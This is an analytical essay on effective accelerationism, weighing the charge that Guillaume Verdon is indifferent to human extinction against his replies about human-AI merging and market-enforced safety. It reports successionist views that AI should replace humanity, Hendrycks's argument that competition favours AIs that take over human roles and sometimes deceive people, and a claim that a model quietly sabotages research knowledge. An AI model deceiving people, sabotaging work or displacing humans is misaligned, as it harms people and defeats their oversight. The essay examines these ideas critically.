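# Effective Accelerationism and Human Extinction: The Charge of Indifference and Guillaume Verdon's Replies

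## What the founders of effective accelerationism wrote about humanity in 2022

Effective accelerationism, written e/acc and pronounced "ee-ack", is a movement whose members want faster technological and economic growth, and above all faster development of artificial intelligence. A handful of people using pseudonyms started it on Twitter in the spring of 2022, and by late 2023 well-known Silicon Valley investors were putting "e/acc" in their profiles. The name combines "effective altruism" and "accelerationism". Effective altruism is a movement whose members use evidence and calculation to try to work out how to do the most good, and many of them regard advanced AI as a possible cause of human extinction. Accelerationism is a family of theories whose adherents want to intensify capitalism and technology until they transform society. Supporters of e/acc share the accelerationists' desire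 for speed and reject the effective altruists' caution. They call people who want to slow AI down "doomers" or "decels".

Critics accuse the movement's founders of not caring whether humans survive the arrival of more intelligent machines. Much of the accusation rests on a few lines that two of the founders published in July 2022, so the exact wording matters.

The best-known founder is Guillaume Verdon, a French Canadian physicist who wrote as "Beff Jezos", a play on the name of Amazon's founder. He worked on quantum machine learning, which aims to run learning algorithms on quantum computers. In *Ep 76* of his podcast *American Optimist*, the investor Joe Lonsdale introduced him as the former quantum deep learning lead at Google X, Alphabet's research laboratory. Verdon left to found Extropic, a company that designs AI hardware based on thermodynamics. In December 2023 Forbes named him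 as the man behind the Beff account, as Fortune (2023) reported. According to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, published on 29 December 2023, the journalists had compared Beff's voice in live audio discussions with recordings of Verdon's talks, and Verdon then confirmed the match.

### The founding texts

Beff announced the movement in a tweet in May 2022, calling it a direct product of the "tech Twitter schizosphere", according to *Tech Strikes Back* in The New Atlantis. The earliest traces in *e/acc (Effective Accelerationism)*, an entry in the internet culture encyclopedia Know Your Meme, date from 31 May and 1 June, when three accounts, including Beff's, took credit for "inventing a new philosophy with the boys". On 31 May one of the three, who signed himself "swarthy", published a newsletter defining the term at length. He was already rejecting the misunderstandings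 that it was effective altruism under another name or that it was right-accelerationism, the reactionary branch of the older accelerationist theory.

Six weeks later, on 10 July 2022, Jezos and bayeslord (2022) published *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, the text that critics quote. They set out the physics they believed underlay the movement and referred readers to swarthy for "the original post". They described the text as point-form notes, quickly put together after a series of conversations. Bayeslord is a second pseudonymous founder, whose identity was still secret when Verdon gave the interview. Verdon most likely meant the *Notes* when he spoke in 2023 of the manifesto he had written with bayeslord.

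Another post, "What the F* is e/acc?", is harder to date. Fridman read its list of goals aloud to Verdon in the interview and treated him as its writer, but didn't give a date or name any co-author. A 2022 date is plausible because, according to The New Atlantis, several users had asked the question in the title in reply to Beff's first announcement. It is certain only that the post existed by December 2023.

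### The passages on human beings

Most of *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* is about thermodynamics, markets and the futility of central planning. Jezos and bayeslord hold that life and intelligence arose because matter tends to arrange itself to capture and use more energy, and that people should help this process. Human beings come up late and briefly, and the word "humanity" occurs once in the body of the text, in a sentence against keeping humanity and civilization fixed "in our current state".

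The line at the centre of the dispute is that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and ...". A substrate is the material a mind runs on, which is brain tissue for humans and would be silicon or something else for a conscious machine, if one existed. The two founders disclaim loyalty to biological minds, but they don't rank machines above people. Having no allegiance to humans is also compatible with a duty to protect them, just as a judge with no allegiance to either party in a lawsuit still has to stop one from robbing the other. But the founders promise humans nothing in this line, and they leave open whether the death of every biological mind would count as a loss if enough minds of another kind carried on.

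The same sentence ends "in contrast to transhumanism". Transhumanism aims to improve human beings through technology, for instance by making them longer-lived and more intelligent, while keeping some continuity with humanity. The contrast implies that transhumanists are loyal to biology, which is only partly true. Some of them, as The Conversation points out, want to upload the mind into digital form and settle the cosmos, while others would stay organic and change their biology through genetic engineering. Those who want to upload are as willing as Beff Jezos to give up the biological substrate. They differ from him on continuity, because uploading is meant to preserve a particular person, with memories and attachments intact. Jezos and bayeslord never mention that requirement and write instead about intelligence in general and where it could go next.

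They then write that "parts of e/acc (e.g. Beff)" consider themselves post-humanists. Posthumanism has other meanings in the humanities, but the founders use it for the view that the future of intelligence need not stay tied to the human form. The qualification "parts of" is often overlooked. From the start, Beff claimed this position for himself and some of his allies, and a person could carry the e/acc label without holding it. The label spread far beyond its founders. By September 2023, one user was joking, in a tweet that Studio Dirt reprinted, that anyone claiming to be Beff should have to name ten e/acc "forks", or offshoots. The qualification does not separate Verdon from the post-humanist position, since he is the example given.

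The founders justify their post-humanist view by arguing that, to spread to the stars, "the light of consciousness/intelligence will have to be ...". To transduce a signal is to convert it from one physical form to another, as a microphone turns sound into electric current. Read strictly, this means that consciousness cannot reach the stars in biological bodies. That is a technical prediction, which someone could believe and still find sad. In the next line, Jezos and bayeslord turn it into a programme by recommending direct work on technologies that would bring this conversion sooner.

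The founders do not say what exactly would cross over or what would happen to the original, and the whole dispute depends on these two questions. What crosses over could be living people, through uploading, or human culture, inherited by machines that people have trained, or consciousness itself, in new minds with no tie to anyone now alive. As for the original, a civilization that sent machine minds to other stars might leave billions of human beings comfortably at home, or it might not. The founders do speak of preservation a line later, where they call life and intelligence a "very special state of matter" and urge that "we" acquire substrate-independence to keep it going. But there they speak of preserving life and intelligence, and "we" could mean the human species or whatever is intelligent at the time.

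The remaining passages appear under their own heading, as answers to "proponents of deceleration and AGI alarmists". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with at least the general abilities of a person. People alarmed about AGI often fear human extinction, so a reader will naturally take these passages as a reply to that fear.

One of these answers is that treating transhumanism as the only moral path is "an awfully anthropocentric view of intelligence", which later generations will see as people now see geocentrism, the belief that the Earth is at the centre of the universe. The comparison is fair as a point about what minds are possible, since human intelligence may well be one kind among many. Verdon made it again in that form on the Lex Fridman Podcast, adding that humanity survived learning that it was not at the centre of the universe and drew practical benefits from the discovery.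 In 2022, though, he and bayeslord used the comparison against a moral view, which it isn't enough to refute. Copernicus corrected a mistake about where the Earth is, and nobody concluded from this that it mattered less what happened to the people living on it. A person can accept that human minds are not central among possible minds and still think it would be terrible if all humans died.

The founders add to the comparison that, for anyone who wants a universe with more intelligence in it, staying "perpetually anchored to the human form" is counter-productive. That may be right given the goal, but the claim takes for granted that the amount of intelligence is the right thing to increase and that one may trade existing people for more of it.

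The founders, Jezos and bayeslord, write that human intelligence and civilization would never have emerged if every species in our ancestry had been afraid of "evolutionary forks from itself". They do not say which kind of fork they have in mind. In software, a fork is a copy of a program that other developers take in a new direction while the original keeps running. If they mean this kind, the remark is benign, because the new minds would exist alongside human ones. But only one of the several human species that once shared the planet is left, and Neanderthals would have had good reason to fear an evolutionary fork. The founders invite readers to approve of evolution's outcome as its winners, while the people now worried about AI expect to be on the losing side.

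They also dismiss the worry that the successors might be "zombies", intelligent but with no inner experience, arguing that such beings would be at an evolutionary disadvantage. This reply shows at least that they wanted consciousness to continue. A commenter under *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cited Beff's stated preference for a world with more consciousness to argue that he would not accept a murderous AI. That preference is a reason to oppose an AI that kills everyone and leaves the universe empty, but a much weaker reason to oppose one that replaces human beings with a larger number of conscious machines.

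### The four goals

"What the F* is e/acc?" is different in tone. The goals Fridman read from it are to increase the energy that "we can harness as a species", with nuclear fission as the near-term means; to increase human flourishing through policies that favour population and economic growth; to create AGI, "the single greatest force multiplier in human history"; and to develop transport between planets and stars "so that humanity can spread beyond the earth". The first goal is called climbing the Kardashev gradient, after a logarithmic scale that ranks civilizations by the power they use. Verdon defines a Type I civilization as one that produces as much power as its planet receives from its sun.

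Here human beings are the ones who gain, and AGI multiplies what they can do. People content to see the human population fall to zero would have little reason to want to raise it. Human flourishing was already a written goal of the movement when Fridman quoted it to Verdon, so Verdon did not take up the subject only when an interviewer pressed him on extinction. But without a date, the post can't be used as evidence that the founders were writing this way in 2022, and the text that certainly dates from that year contains nothing like the second goal.

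The two posts also seem to conflict about space, since according to one, consciousness has to leave biology behind to reach the stars, while the other has humanity going there. Both can be true if ships carry human beings around the solar system and machine minds go further, or if "humanity" means whatever descends from us, including machines. On the second reading, the pro-human language would be sincere but would offer biological humans no assurance about their own future.

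### The debt to Nick Land

In a footnote, Jezos and bayeslord credit the idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence to Nick Land, the English philosopher whose 1990s writings are the main source of contemporary accelerationism. In this view, markets behave like a mind, gathering information about what is useful and shifting resources towards it with nobody in charge. The founders add a thermodynamic explanation and keep some of Land's vocabulary, including "technocapital singularity" for the limit the process moves towards.

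Jezos and bayeslord also share Land's doubts about steering. In *A Quick and Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* (2017), Land describes a brake failure in which societies' capacity to decide anything is imploding and "events increasingly just happen". Jezos and bayeslord think it practically impossible for planners to control something as chaotic as a civilization. But their tone is very different from Land's. He presents the disintegration of the human species as something sufficiently advanced machines will bring about, and he neither softens this nor proposes any way to prevent it. The founders of e/acc invite people to join in and promise "greater and smarter civilizations". Verdon told Fridman that he had wanted to engineer "viral optimism" to counter the gloom about technology he saw around him in late 2021 and early 2022.

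The optimism is a matter of tone, not a guarantee. The one substantive difference is that Jezos and bayeslord want to preserve conscious intelligence, whereas the process Land describes doesn't depend on anyone's approval and preserves nothing in particular. Land has since expressed support for e/acc, which suggests that he, at least, doesn't think the difference is large.

### How literally to take Beff Jezos

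Verdon said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that he opened an anonymous account to experiment with ideas he felt unable to voice under his name. In the early days, he said, he thought of Beff as a character and would take his own thoughts and extrapolate them "to a bit more extreme". He compared writing under a pseudonym to taking a position in a debate. He described the posts on principles and tenets as "kind of my experimentation" with applying thermodynamics to the world at large. If this account is accurate, Verdon's private view in 2022 was presumably milder than the one he posted, and readers should discount some of what he wrote as Beff.

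But Verdon also said that the movement grew under the radar at first because it was "camouflaged as sort of meta-ironic", a style in which the audience cannot tell whether the speaker is serious. He said that he and his friends would "sneak in deep truths" in the jokes and memes. If so, readers cannot dismiss an unsettling line on the ground that Beff was only joking, because the jokes were meant to convey serious ideas.

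Neither explanation helps much with the *Notes*. The camouflage explanation fits the tweets and cartoons, but the bullet points of July 2022, which bayeslord also signed, contain hardly any jokes. Verdon may have exaggerated, but he has not said which sentences he exaggerated. He also told Fridman that the distinction between himself and Beff had been fading even before Forbes named him, and that by the time of the interview the two identities had "fully merged".

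## What the charge of indifference claims

Critics who accuse Verdon of not caring whether humans survive attribute four different views to him, often in the same paragraph. Anyone who holds one of these views has a reason to build AI faster, or at least no reason to slow down, which is probably why people treat them as one. But the views are very different, and the evidence that Verdon holds them varies widely.

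### Four claims and two kinds of extinction

The mildest view is substrate neutrality, which holds that minds matter equally whether they run on biological tissue or on something else. The second, acceptance, is the view that a future without humans could be as good as one with them. Preference is the view that people ought to replace humans with machines. Dismissal of risk is a forecast that AI is too unlikely to kill everyone for the possibility to guide policy.

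Only acceptance is indifference in the ordinary sense. Someone who counts a conscious machine's life as equal to a human's still values human lives, and by that standard eight billion human deaths would be about the worst event in history. Someone who prefers replacement isn't indifferent either, since he wants one of the two outcomes. And dismissing the risk doesn't show how much a person would mind the disaster. A mother who lets her children play in the road because she wrongly thinks it is closed to traffic may be careless, but that doesn't mean she doesn't love them.

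The word "extinction" is ambiguous too. The Independent reported that critics objected to the e/acc founder's "stated comfort" with the possibility of machines replacing biological humans, and that a supporter named Pandey answered that this would be evolution rather than extinction. It could be both. Here, species extinction means that *Homo sapiens* ends as a biological species, and total extinction means that nobody continuous with us is left, neither anyone who remembers having been human nor anyone who descends from such a person. A species that slowly changes into another, each generation raising the next, undergoes only species extinction, while one that starves because a rival takes its food undergoes both. Biologists would call either process evolution, so we can't tell from Pandey's answer which he expects.

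In Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, Émile Torres, a philosopher who criticizes both e/acc and effective altruism, accuses Silicon Valley billionaires of deliberately muddling public discussion of extinction. Torres cites a survey in which 55% of Americans were very or somewhat worried that advanced AI could threaten the existence of the human race. Those people were presumably imagining everyone dead, not everyone living inside computers. A technologist who tells them that extinction is unlikely may mean only that minds of some kind will continue to exist.

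Three imaginary cases help distinguish these claims. No AI kills anyone in them, so a person's reactions depend on his values rather than on how dangerous he thinks AI is.

Suppose an asteroid kills every human being while conscious AIs survive. This is species extinction and, unless the AIs count as our descendants, total extinction as well. Someone who is glad that the AIs survived values non-biological minds. But he need not think a future without humans is as good as one with them, because he is comparing the AIs' survival with a universe that has no minds in it.

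If everyone uploaded by choice, the species would end, but whether anyone had died would depend on whether an upload is the same person or a copy that starts when the original stops. Philosophers have not settled that question. Someone who believes that uploads are the same people can welcome this future while caring about every human being alive. If he is wrong, everyone will have died, but his mistake is about personal identity, not about how much people are worth.

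In the hardest case, births dwindle, the last humans die of old age and only AIs remain. Nobody is murdered and nobody uploads, yet no one continuous with us survives, unless machines that learned from human culture count. Someone who would be content with this outcome, provided that the machines were conscious and numerous, accepts a future without humans, even if he would fight an AI that killed people. The e/acc goal of policies that favour population growth suggests that the founders would want to stop the decline, though that goal comes from the undated post.

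### The argument, premise by premise

Critics seldom spell out how they get from the 2022 texts to the conclusion that the founders accept human extinction. Their reasoning seems to be this:

1. The founders think that what matters is the amount of intelligence or consciousness in the universe.
2. They think that staying tied to the human form lowers that amount.
3. They give human survival no weight of its own.
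4. So they must find human extinction acceptable, as long as enough intelligence or consciousness remains.

Decent evidence supports the claim about amounts, although in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* the founders speak at various points of increasing energy use, utility, intelligence and consciousness, and never rank them. They can do without a ranking because they suppose that intelligence becomes conscious once it passes a certain scale, so more intelligence eventually brings more consciousness. If they are wrong about that, the universe could become much more intelligent while losing everyone able to enjoy it. The founders come close to stating the claim about the human form in their remark about staying anchored to it.

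But these two premises don't establish that the founders are indifferent to human extinction. Humans add some intelligence and consciousness, so a galaxy full of machine minds has more of both if humans still live on Earth, unless machines would get more from the resources those humans use. A person could accept both premises, want intelligence to spread far beyond the human form, and still want humanity to survive to see it. To rule this out, critics must show that the founders see no value in human survival beyond what humans add to the total. If the first premise means that this total is the *only* thing that matters, it already includes that claim, and critics must prove it as part of the premise.

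The value of a future can be written as *I* + *wH*, where *I* is the amount of intelligence or consciousness from every source, *H* is 1 if humans survive and 0 if they don't, and *w* is the extra weight a person gives to human survival. The critics charge that the founders set *w* to 0. In that case, an extinction that leaves *I* unchanged makes the future no worse. If *w* is greater than 0, extinction is always a loss in itself, though a big enough gain in *I* can outweigh it.

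For people with cosmic ambitions, the gains from growth can be very large. In Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, Torres quotes an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that our civilization controls about 12 trillion watts, while one that harnessed the whole universe would control 4 × 10^46 watts, more than 10^33 times as much. If intelligence grew even roughly in line with energy, almost any fixed weight on human survival would be negligible by comparison. To reassure anyone, a defender of e/acc would therefore have to show that Verdon treats human survival as something people may not trade away for growth, not just that he would regret our extinction.

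The main evidence that *w* is zero is that the founders never mention human survival having value of its own, though they never deny it either. An omission like this usually proves little, especially in hasty notes. But in this passage they were answering people who fear that AI will kill everyone, and "we want humans to survive too" would have been the obvious thing to write, so its absence is a reason for suspicion, though well short of proof.

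### Values or forecasts

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a long-running newsletter on AI, made the bluntest version of the accusation in a LessWrong post in December 2023, just after Forbes revealed Verdon's identity. According to Mowshowitz, Verdon advocates actions that he thinks would probably kill everyone, has said outright that he is fine with that, and believes the result would be good. Within a few lines, Mowshowitz moves from accusing Verdon of accepting this outcome (being "fine" with it) to accusing him of something closer to preferring it (thinking it "good"). He does not accuse Verdon of dismissing the risk, since he says Verdon expects the deaths.

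The *Notes* don't go this far. The founders don't recommend getting rid of biological minds or estimate the chance that everyone dies. The accusation is best treated as Mowshowitz's reading of Verdon, which he held with some confidence and thought Verdon would endorse. He did not extend it to the whole movement. He wrote that surveys suggested perhaps 15% of the people with "e/acc" in their Twitter profiles agreed with the position, while the majority wanted humans to survive. He didn't describe the surveys or give the wording of the question, so the figure is a rough guide at best. If it is roughly right, critics can't infer from the label what an e/acc supporter thinks about extinction.

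Mowshowitz's picture of Verdon became more complicated after Verdon debated Connor Leahy, an AI safety advocate who wants firm limits on the technology. In *On the debate between Jezos and Leahy*, Mowshowitz complains that Verdon kept making a reasonable claim and then switching to a far stronger one. He also notes that Verdon admitted, at least once, that free energy and growth were not the only things he valued for their own sake. If so, Verdon isn't the pure growth-maximizer of the earlier post. But the admission, as Mowshowitz reports it, doesn't specify the other values, which may or may not include human survival.

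Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI will probably kill everyone, doubted that he and Verdon had anything to debate. According to Mowshowitz, Yudkowsky's view is that the two don't seem to disagree about which actions lead to which outcomes, but he considers the outcome terrible and Verdon considers it good. Emmett Shear, who ran OpenAI for a few days in November 2023, held a similar view of effective altruists and e/acc supporters. In an interview that Language Log's *Effective X* (2023) quotes, he called them "mostly the same people", divided only by "a value judgment" on whether humanity getting wiped out is a problem.

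Torres thinks the main disagreement is about the risk. Truthdig quotes Verdon as giving an existential catastrophe from AGI a "zero or near zero probability". If he means that AI will almost certainly not kill us, Yudkowsky has misunderstood the disagreement, and Mowshowitz is wrong to say that Verdon thinks his own programme would probably kill everyone.

However, "existential" risk may not mean the risk of human extinction here. Torres also quotes Verdon as wanting to minimize existential risk "to life itself, as a whole", which Verdon contrasts with a narrower concern for humanity. Someone who counts only the end of all life as an existential catastrophe could put the risk near zero and still expect machines to replace humans. Yudkowsky and Torres could then both be partly right. To settle this, Verdon would have to say how likely he thinks human extinction is, and which sense of extinction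 he means.

The defence that Verdon would reject a murderous AI because he values consciousness came from a comment under Mowshowitz's post. The commenter was passing on, with permission, what a friend had written on Discord, and stressed that the opinions were not their own. The friend, who identified as neither an effective altruist nor e/acc, found it "horrifically disingenuous" to infer from substrate neutrality that someone is fine with a murderous AI. The friend also said that Verdon trusts markets to align AI, meaning to make it act in ways that suit people. Because killing humanity would be a vast economic loss, the friend argued, anyone with that trust will not expect faster progress to end in extinction. The friend called e/acc an "alignment by default" philosophy.

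Whatever the merits of trusting markets, the friend is right about the inference. A person can be neutral about substrates, expect AI to be safe and still be horrified by the thought of it killing anyone. The defence is weaker against the charge of acceptance. The asteroid and the dwindling births were the friend's own examples, and the friend wrote that from the e/acc perspective it would be good for AI to survive in both cases. Nearly everyone would agree about the asteroid. Dwindling births, however, would leave time to act, and the friend doesn't say whether e/acc supporters would want to.

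### The comparison with longtermism

Many of e/acc's opponents are longtermists, who consider improving the far future a key moral priority. Torres argues that they are no more loyal to biology than Verdon is. Ord writes that preserving humanity forever as it is now might "squander our legacy". Nick Bostrom, another longtermist philosopher, writes that permanently ruling out a transformation of human nature might itself be an existential catastrophe. Longtermists picture trillions of digital people living in computer simulations. William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, holds that if future people are well enough off, a civilization that is "twice as large is twice as good".

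Torres calls the conflict between the two camps a "family dispute", and people with different sympathies agree. The friend quoted on LessWrong repeated a remark that the conflict looked like "transhumanist infighting". Giulio Prisco, an enthusiast for space expansion, welcomed the movement in Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* (2023). He sees in it the spirit of earlier groups such as the extropians, libertarian transhumanists of the 1990s.

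Substrate neutrality alone therefore can't show that e/acc is indifferent to human extinction, or it would show the same of many of the accusers. Torres would accuse both e/acc and the longtermists, and considers them equally dangerous. But showing that longtermists share Verdon's neutrality doesn't show that they accept a future without humans. Torres infers that they do from a remark by Bostrom, who lists the replacement of biological intelligence by machines that lack consciousness as one kind of existential catastrophe. Torres takes this to imply that replacement by conscious machines "would be fine". The remark doesn't imply that, because Bostrom can call one kind of replacement a catastrophe without holding that other kinds are acceptable.

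The remark shows a difference that Torres does not discuss. Longtermists take seriously the worry that our successors might have no inner experience, while Verdon and bayeslord dismiss it on evolutionary grounds. Both camps dread a universe without consciousness, which Verdon and a colleague called "the absolute worst outcome", according to Truthdig. If Verdon and bayeslord are wrong about what evolution favours, the technologies they want to accelerate could produce such a universe.

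### Successionism in 2026

By 2026 the accusation had widened from one founder to a movement. In Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), Sigal Samuel describes the "AI successionists", who regard AI as humanity's rightful heir. They openly prefer that AI take over, even if humans go extinct as a result, and think it wrong to suppress AI or even to align it with human values. Samuel dates an early sign of this view to 2015, when Google's co-founder Larry Page accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" because Musk didn't want digital minds to take over. In her account, e/acc amplified a vision that already existed.

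Her evidence about Verdon himself is thin. She quotes his line about having no particular allegiance to the biological substrate, his description of e/acc as a "meta-religion", and his phrase about "having faith", which in the *Notes* refers to faith in "the dynamical adaptation process". The claim that he wants AI as fast as possible "even at the expense of humanity" is her own interpretation. The quotations support the view that he is neutral about substrate and greatly trusts evolution and markets. His writing may well have encouraged successionists, but they may have drawn conclusions from it that he did not.

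Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, is much more explicit. He organizes meetings about building a "Worthy Successor", an AI so far beyond us that we would want it to replace humanity. Samuel attended one at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025, where the audience included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Faggella compared humanity to a torch that carries the flame of consciousness. If AI could carry the flame much further, he asked, shouldn't we let it? When Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, argued that AI should remain a tool, Faggella told him that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him.

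Over drinks afterwards, a biologist looked forward to humans merging with AI, though only a select group would make the transition. A researcher at a major AI company said it was okay if no humans survived, because the human spirit would live on in AIs that had learned from human text. This stretches the idea of continuity so far that hardly anything would count as total extinction, since a people who all died but left behind a good library would also count as surviving.

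Other prominent people have said similar things in public. Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award in 2025, compared AIs to children and asked who would want a button to turn a child off. When the writer David A. Price asked whether he would be at peace with AIs deciding to wipe out humanity, Sutton replied, "I don't think there's anything sacred about human DNA" (quoted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*). In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Jan Kulveit suggests that such views appeal to people building something that might end humanity because they need a story in which they are the heroes and the future is good. Successionism is one such story, though the belief that the risk is low is more common. This may explain why people hold the view, but it isn't evidence for or against it.

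Samuel's own objection is that value is always value *to someone*, and that human beings are valuable to themselves however they look from a cosmic standpoint. Faggella could answer that conscious AIs would be someone too. That would be a reason to count them alongside us, but it wouldn't justify letting them replace us.

Faggella proposes that humanity should step aside for machines, which Verdon and bayeslord never do in the *Notes*. But he wants humans to give way only to a successor that deserves it. The founders set no such condition and expect competition to ensure the quality of whatever comes next.

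## Verdon's reply that humans will merge with AI and markets will keep it safe

Verdon had a good opportunity to reject the charge plainly when Fridman asked him on the Lex Fridman Podcast (00:50:13) whether he was concerned that AI would replace humans, but he answered neither yes nor no. He said he had realized as a physicist that people might have to "offload to machines" to understand the universe, and that giving up a bit of agency in this way had brought them far more leverage over the world. He said humanity could now make a similar tradeoff with AI. He granted that "we may dilute ourselves", since many workers might be AIs, but he expected people who combined with AI to become much more prosperous.

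Verdon then said (00:51:49) that humans will most likely augment themselves with AI, by using machines closely or merging with them. He thought this had already begun with phones and wearable devices. He also expected there to be AI "not anchored to anything biological", and said that it and augmented humans "will coexist".

This future includes people, which counts against the claim that Verdon would prefer machines to replace us. At 01:36:14, while talking about hostile aliens, he said it was important for humans to become "formidable" so that nothing, whether AI or aliens, could disrupt them. Truthdig also quotes him calling augmentation the "transhumanist path forward". He and bayeslord were much less warm toward transhumanism in 2022.

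### If the forecast is wrong

People can predict an outcome without caring whether it happens, so Verdon's forecast doesn't show how much he would mind if it failed. It might fail, for example, because human partners only slowed the machines down. He didn't tell Fridman what he would want in that case.

He came closest at 00:56:42, when he appealed to people who don't exist yet. Verdon said we must build a larger civilization, which would have a higher carrying capacity (the population it can support), "out of responsibility to the future humans we could carry". Someone who didn't care whether humans existed would hardly feel responsible to future ones. The remark naturally reads as concern for those people themselves, though he may value them only for the intelligence they would add to the universe.

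However, a responsibility to future humans is also a reason to be careful, because extinction would prevent them from existing. Suppose humanity could flourish for a million years, and racing ahead would make that flourishing start ten years sooner. The gain is ten years in a million, or one part in 100,000. If racing raises the chance of extinction by more than 1 in 100,000, the expected loss to future people is greater than the gain.

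Verdon would reject this comparison. At 00:56:14 he described the alternative to acceleration as a "hard cutoff" in which we never build the technology, and a permanent ban could deprive future people of a great deal. When Fridman asked whether there was a middle ground, Verdon replied that "the market will exhibit caution". His appeal to future humans therefore depends on his faith in markets.

Augmentation had already drawn an objection a month before the interview, in Wolf Tivy's *Make Yourself Human Again* (Palladium, November 2023). Tivy, the magazine's editor-at-large, described asking accelerationists about extinction. Some, whom he calls naive optimists, told him that technology had always been good. Others, the "honest extinctionists", accepted that AI would take over humanity's niche, and sometimes added that "we" would have to improve to survive. To Tivy, this "just seems to amount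 to the same thing". He doesn't explain why, but one possible reason is that people who must keep up with machines will replace whatever slows them down, which will often be the human part. After enough upgrades, the survivors may be machines with human ancestors.

The best answer to Tivy is that gradual, chosen change is very different from being killed. A woman of eighty may share few opinions with the girl she was at five, but nobody thinks the girl was murdered. If people took each step willingly, remembered their earlier lives and went on loving the same people, the species might end without anyone dying as a result.

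That works only if the steps are gradual and people are free to refuse them. Verdon cast doubt on that freedom when he said at 00:53:10 that people could either join the acceleration or "get left behind" and return to the forest without technology. Someone who accepts a brain implant because the alternative is destitution has consented only in a weak sense. Verdon also did not say what augmented people would owe to anyone who chose to live without technology.

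### Breeding safe AI

Verdon bases his argument about markets on liability. Whoever deploys an AI system, he said at 00:36:57, "is liable for or should be liable for what it does". A company that puts AI into its products will avoid unreliable systems because it would have to pay for their failures. Developers must then build reliable, aligned systems to win it as a customer. Independent auditors would "naturally pop up", he added at 00:39:47, because customers would want proof. He thinks this would work better than heavy regulation, which he expects the biggest companies to write in their own favour.

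At 00:54:36 he put the same idea in evolutionary terms. He proposed counting a neural network as alive while someone is running copies of it. People pay to run the useful networks and drop the rest, so he argued that their choices shape AI much as breeders turned wolves into dogs.

The words "or should be" matter because, if deployers aren't yet liable for the harm they do, legislators or courts have to make them liable before the market can work as Verdon describes. He and his opponents may therefore disagree less than they seem to. Fridman read him four recommendations from a 2023 report by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other AI researchers, including one to make companies liable for foreseeable and preventable harm. Verdon called a fixed share of research funding for safety "very arbitrary", but he didn't object to liability.

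A harder problem is that buyers mostly care about harm to themselves. Verdon and Connor Leahy discussed leaded gasoline for about eight minutes in ML Street Talk's three-hour episode *Showdown Between e/acc Leader And Doomer* (3 February 2024). The example is awkward for anyone who trusts markets to make products safe. Drivers bought leaded fuel for decades because engines ran better on it, while the lead poisoned people who had no part in the sale.

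According to *On the debate between Jezos and Leahy*, Leahy argued that society has to put bounds on competition and that the state enforces them, by force if necessary. Verdon later accused him on Twitter of calling for violence. Mowshowitz rejected the accusation as obvious nonsense, since Leahy was describing how law ordinarily works. Verdon's own proposal needs such a bound, because a company pays damages only if a court can compel it to. The threat of a lawsuit also cannot deter harms that leave no one alive to sue, such as human extinction.

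Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, agrees with Verdon that AI development is an evolutionary process but draws the opposite conclusion. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he argues that natural selection needs only variation, some inheritance of traits and unequal success in spreading, and that AI systems can meet all three conditions. Companies and armies compete, so those that let AI make decisions without waiting for human approval will tend to get ahead. The systems that spread would be the ones best at taking over human jobs and gaining influence, sometimes by deceiving people. Evolution rarely produces creatures that put another species' interests before their own, and Hendrycks thinks the same could be true of AIs. This could happen without anyone intending it, as each company tries not to fall behind.

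When Fridman put a short version of this to him at 00:53:54, Verdon replied that humans plus AI make "a very powerful combination". He said it was "not clear" to him that pure AI would "select out" the combination, apparently meaning outcompete it. That is a modest claim about something human survival may depend on. In chess, a human and a computer working together could for some years beat a computer alone, but as the programs improved, the human had less and less to add. If the same happened across the economy, the competition Verdon relies on would start to favour AI working without humans.

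Verdon and Hendrycks disagree about what selection will reward, which depends on who does the selecting. Dog breeders stayed in charge of their dogs for thousands of years and could easily see which ones bit. People can select AI systems in the same way as long as they control the money and can tell good systems from bad ones. Verdon gave Fridman no reason to think either condition would last.

Verdon has himself complained about what the market produces. In Manifold's *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, an interview online by early July 2026, he accused the AI company Anthropic of pursuing a single dominant AI "even though that's not what the market wants" and of having its Fable model quietly sabotage knowledge about machine learning. If he is right, a leading company can work against its customers' wishes and remain a leader. He thinks more competition is the cure, but that takes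 time.

### Takeoff, p(doom) and concentrated power

Verdon expects there to be time because he doubts that AI will improve in a sudden leap. At 00:42:35 he said that he expected "one big exponential" rather than a hyperbolic singularity. A quantity whose growth rate is proportional to its size grows exponentially and never becomes infinite. If the rate is proportional to the square of its size, it grows hyperbolically and would reach infinity on a definite date, which is physically impossible. At 02:25:09 he argued from his own work on using AI to engineer matter that learning to control matter at tiny scales takes many experiments or computationally demanding simulations, so an AI that reached human level couldn't suddenly start assembling nanobots.

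This is a good reason to doubt stories in which the world ends overnight. But exponential growth can still outpace courts and customers if the doubling time is short. Hendrycks's argument also doesn't depend on a sudden leap, because steady competition could displace people over decades.

Fridman then asked Verdon for his p(doom), the probability he assigns to AI eventually killing all or most humans. "I don't have a p(doom)," Verdon said at 01:00:40. He considers such numbers sloppy. He argued that evolution has made people, especially anxious ones, dwell on frightening futures, so they never consider a fair sample of what could happen. He also thinks civilization is chaotic, meaning that small uncertainties about the present grow exponentially into large ones about the future.

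Verdon has a point about bias, but optimists have biases too, and he told Manifold that he had to be a "slightly insane optimist" to start his company. Chaos makes the future hard to predict, but it doesn't make disaster unlikely. People sensibly insure their houses against floods even though nobody can forecast the weather on a particular day next year.

His refusal is also hard to reconcile with the "zero or near zero probability" that Torres quotes him as giving an existential catastrophe from AI. If nobody can estimate the risk, Verdon can't know that it is close to zero. He did say at 01:03:23 that he asks doomers to trace the chain of events leading to our doom and give a probability for each step, and that he very often finds a step that is "unphysical or highly unlikely". He could therefore consider every story he has heard improbable without having a number for the total. But to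 put the total near zero, he would also have to rule out the routes to disaster that nobody has thought of, and he can't do that if civilization is as chaotic as he says.

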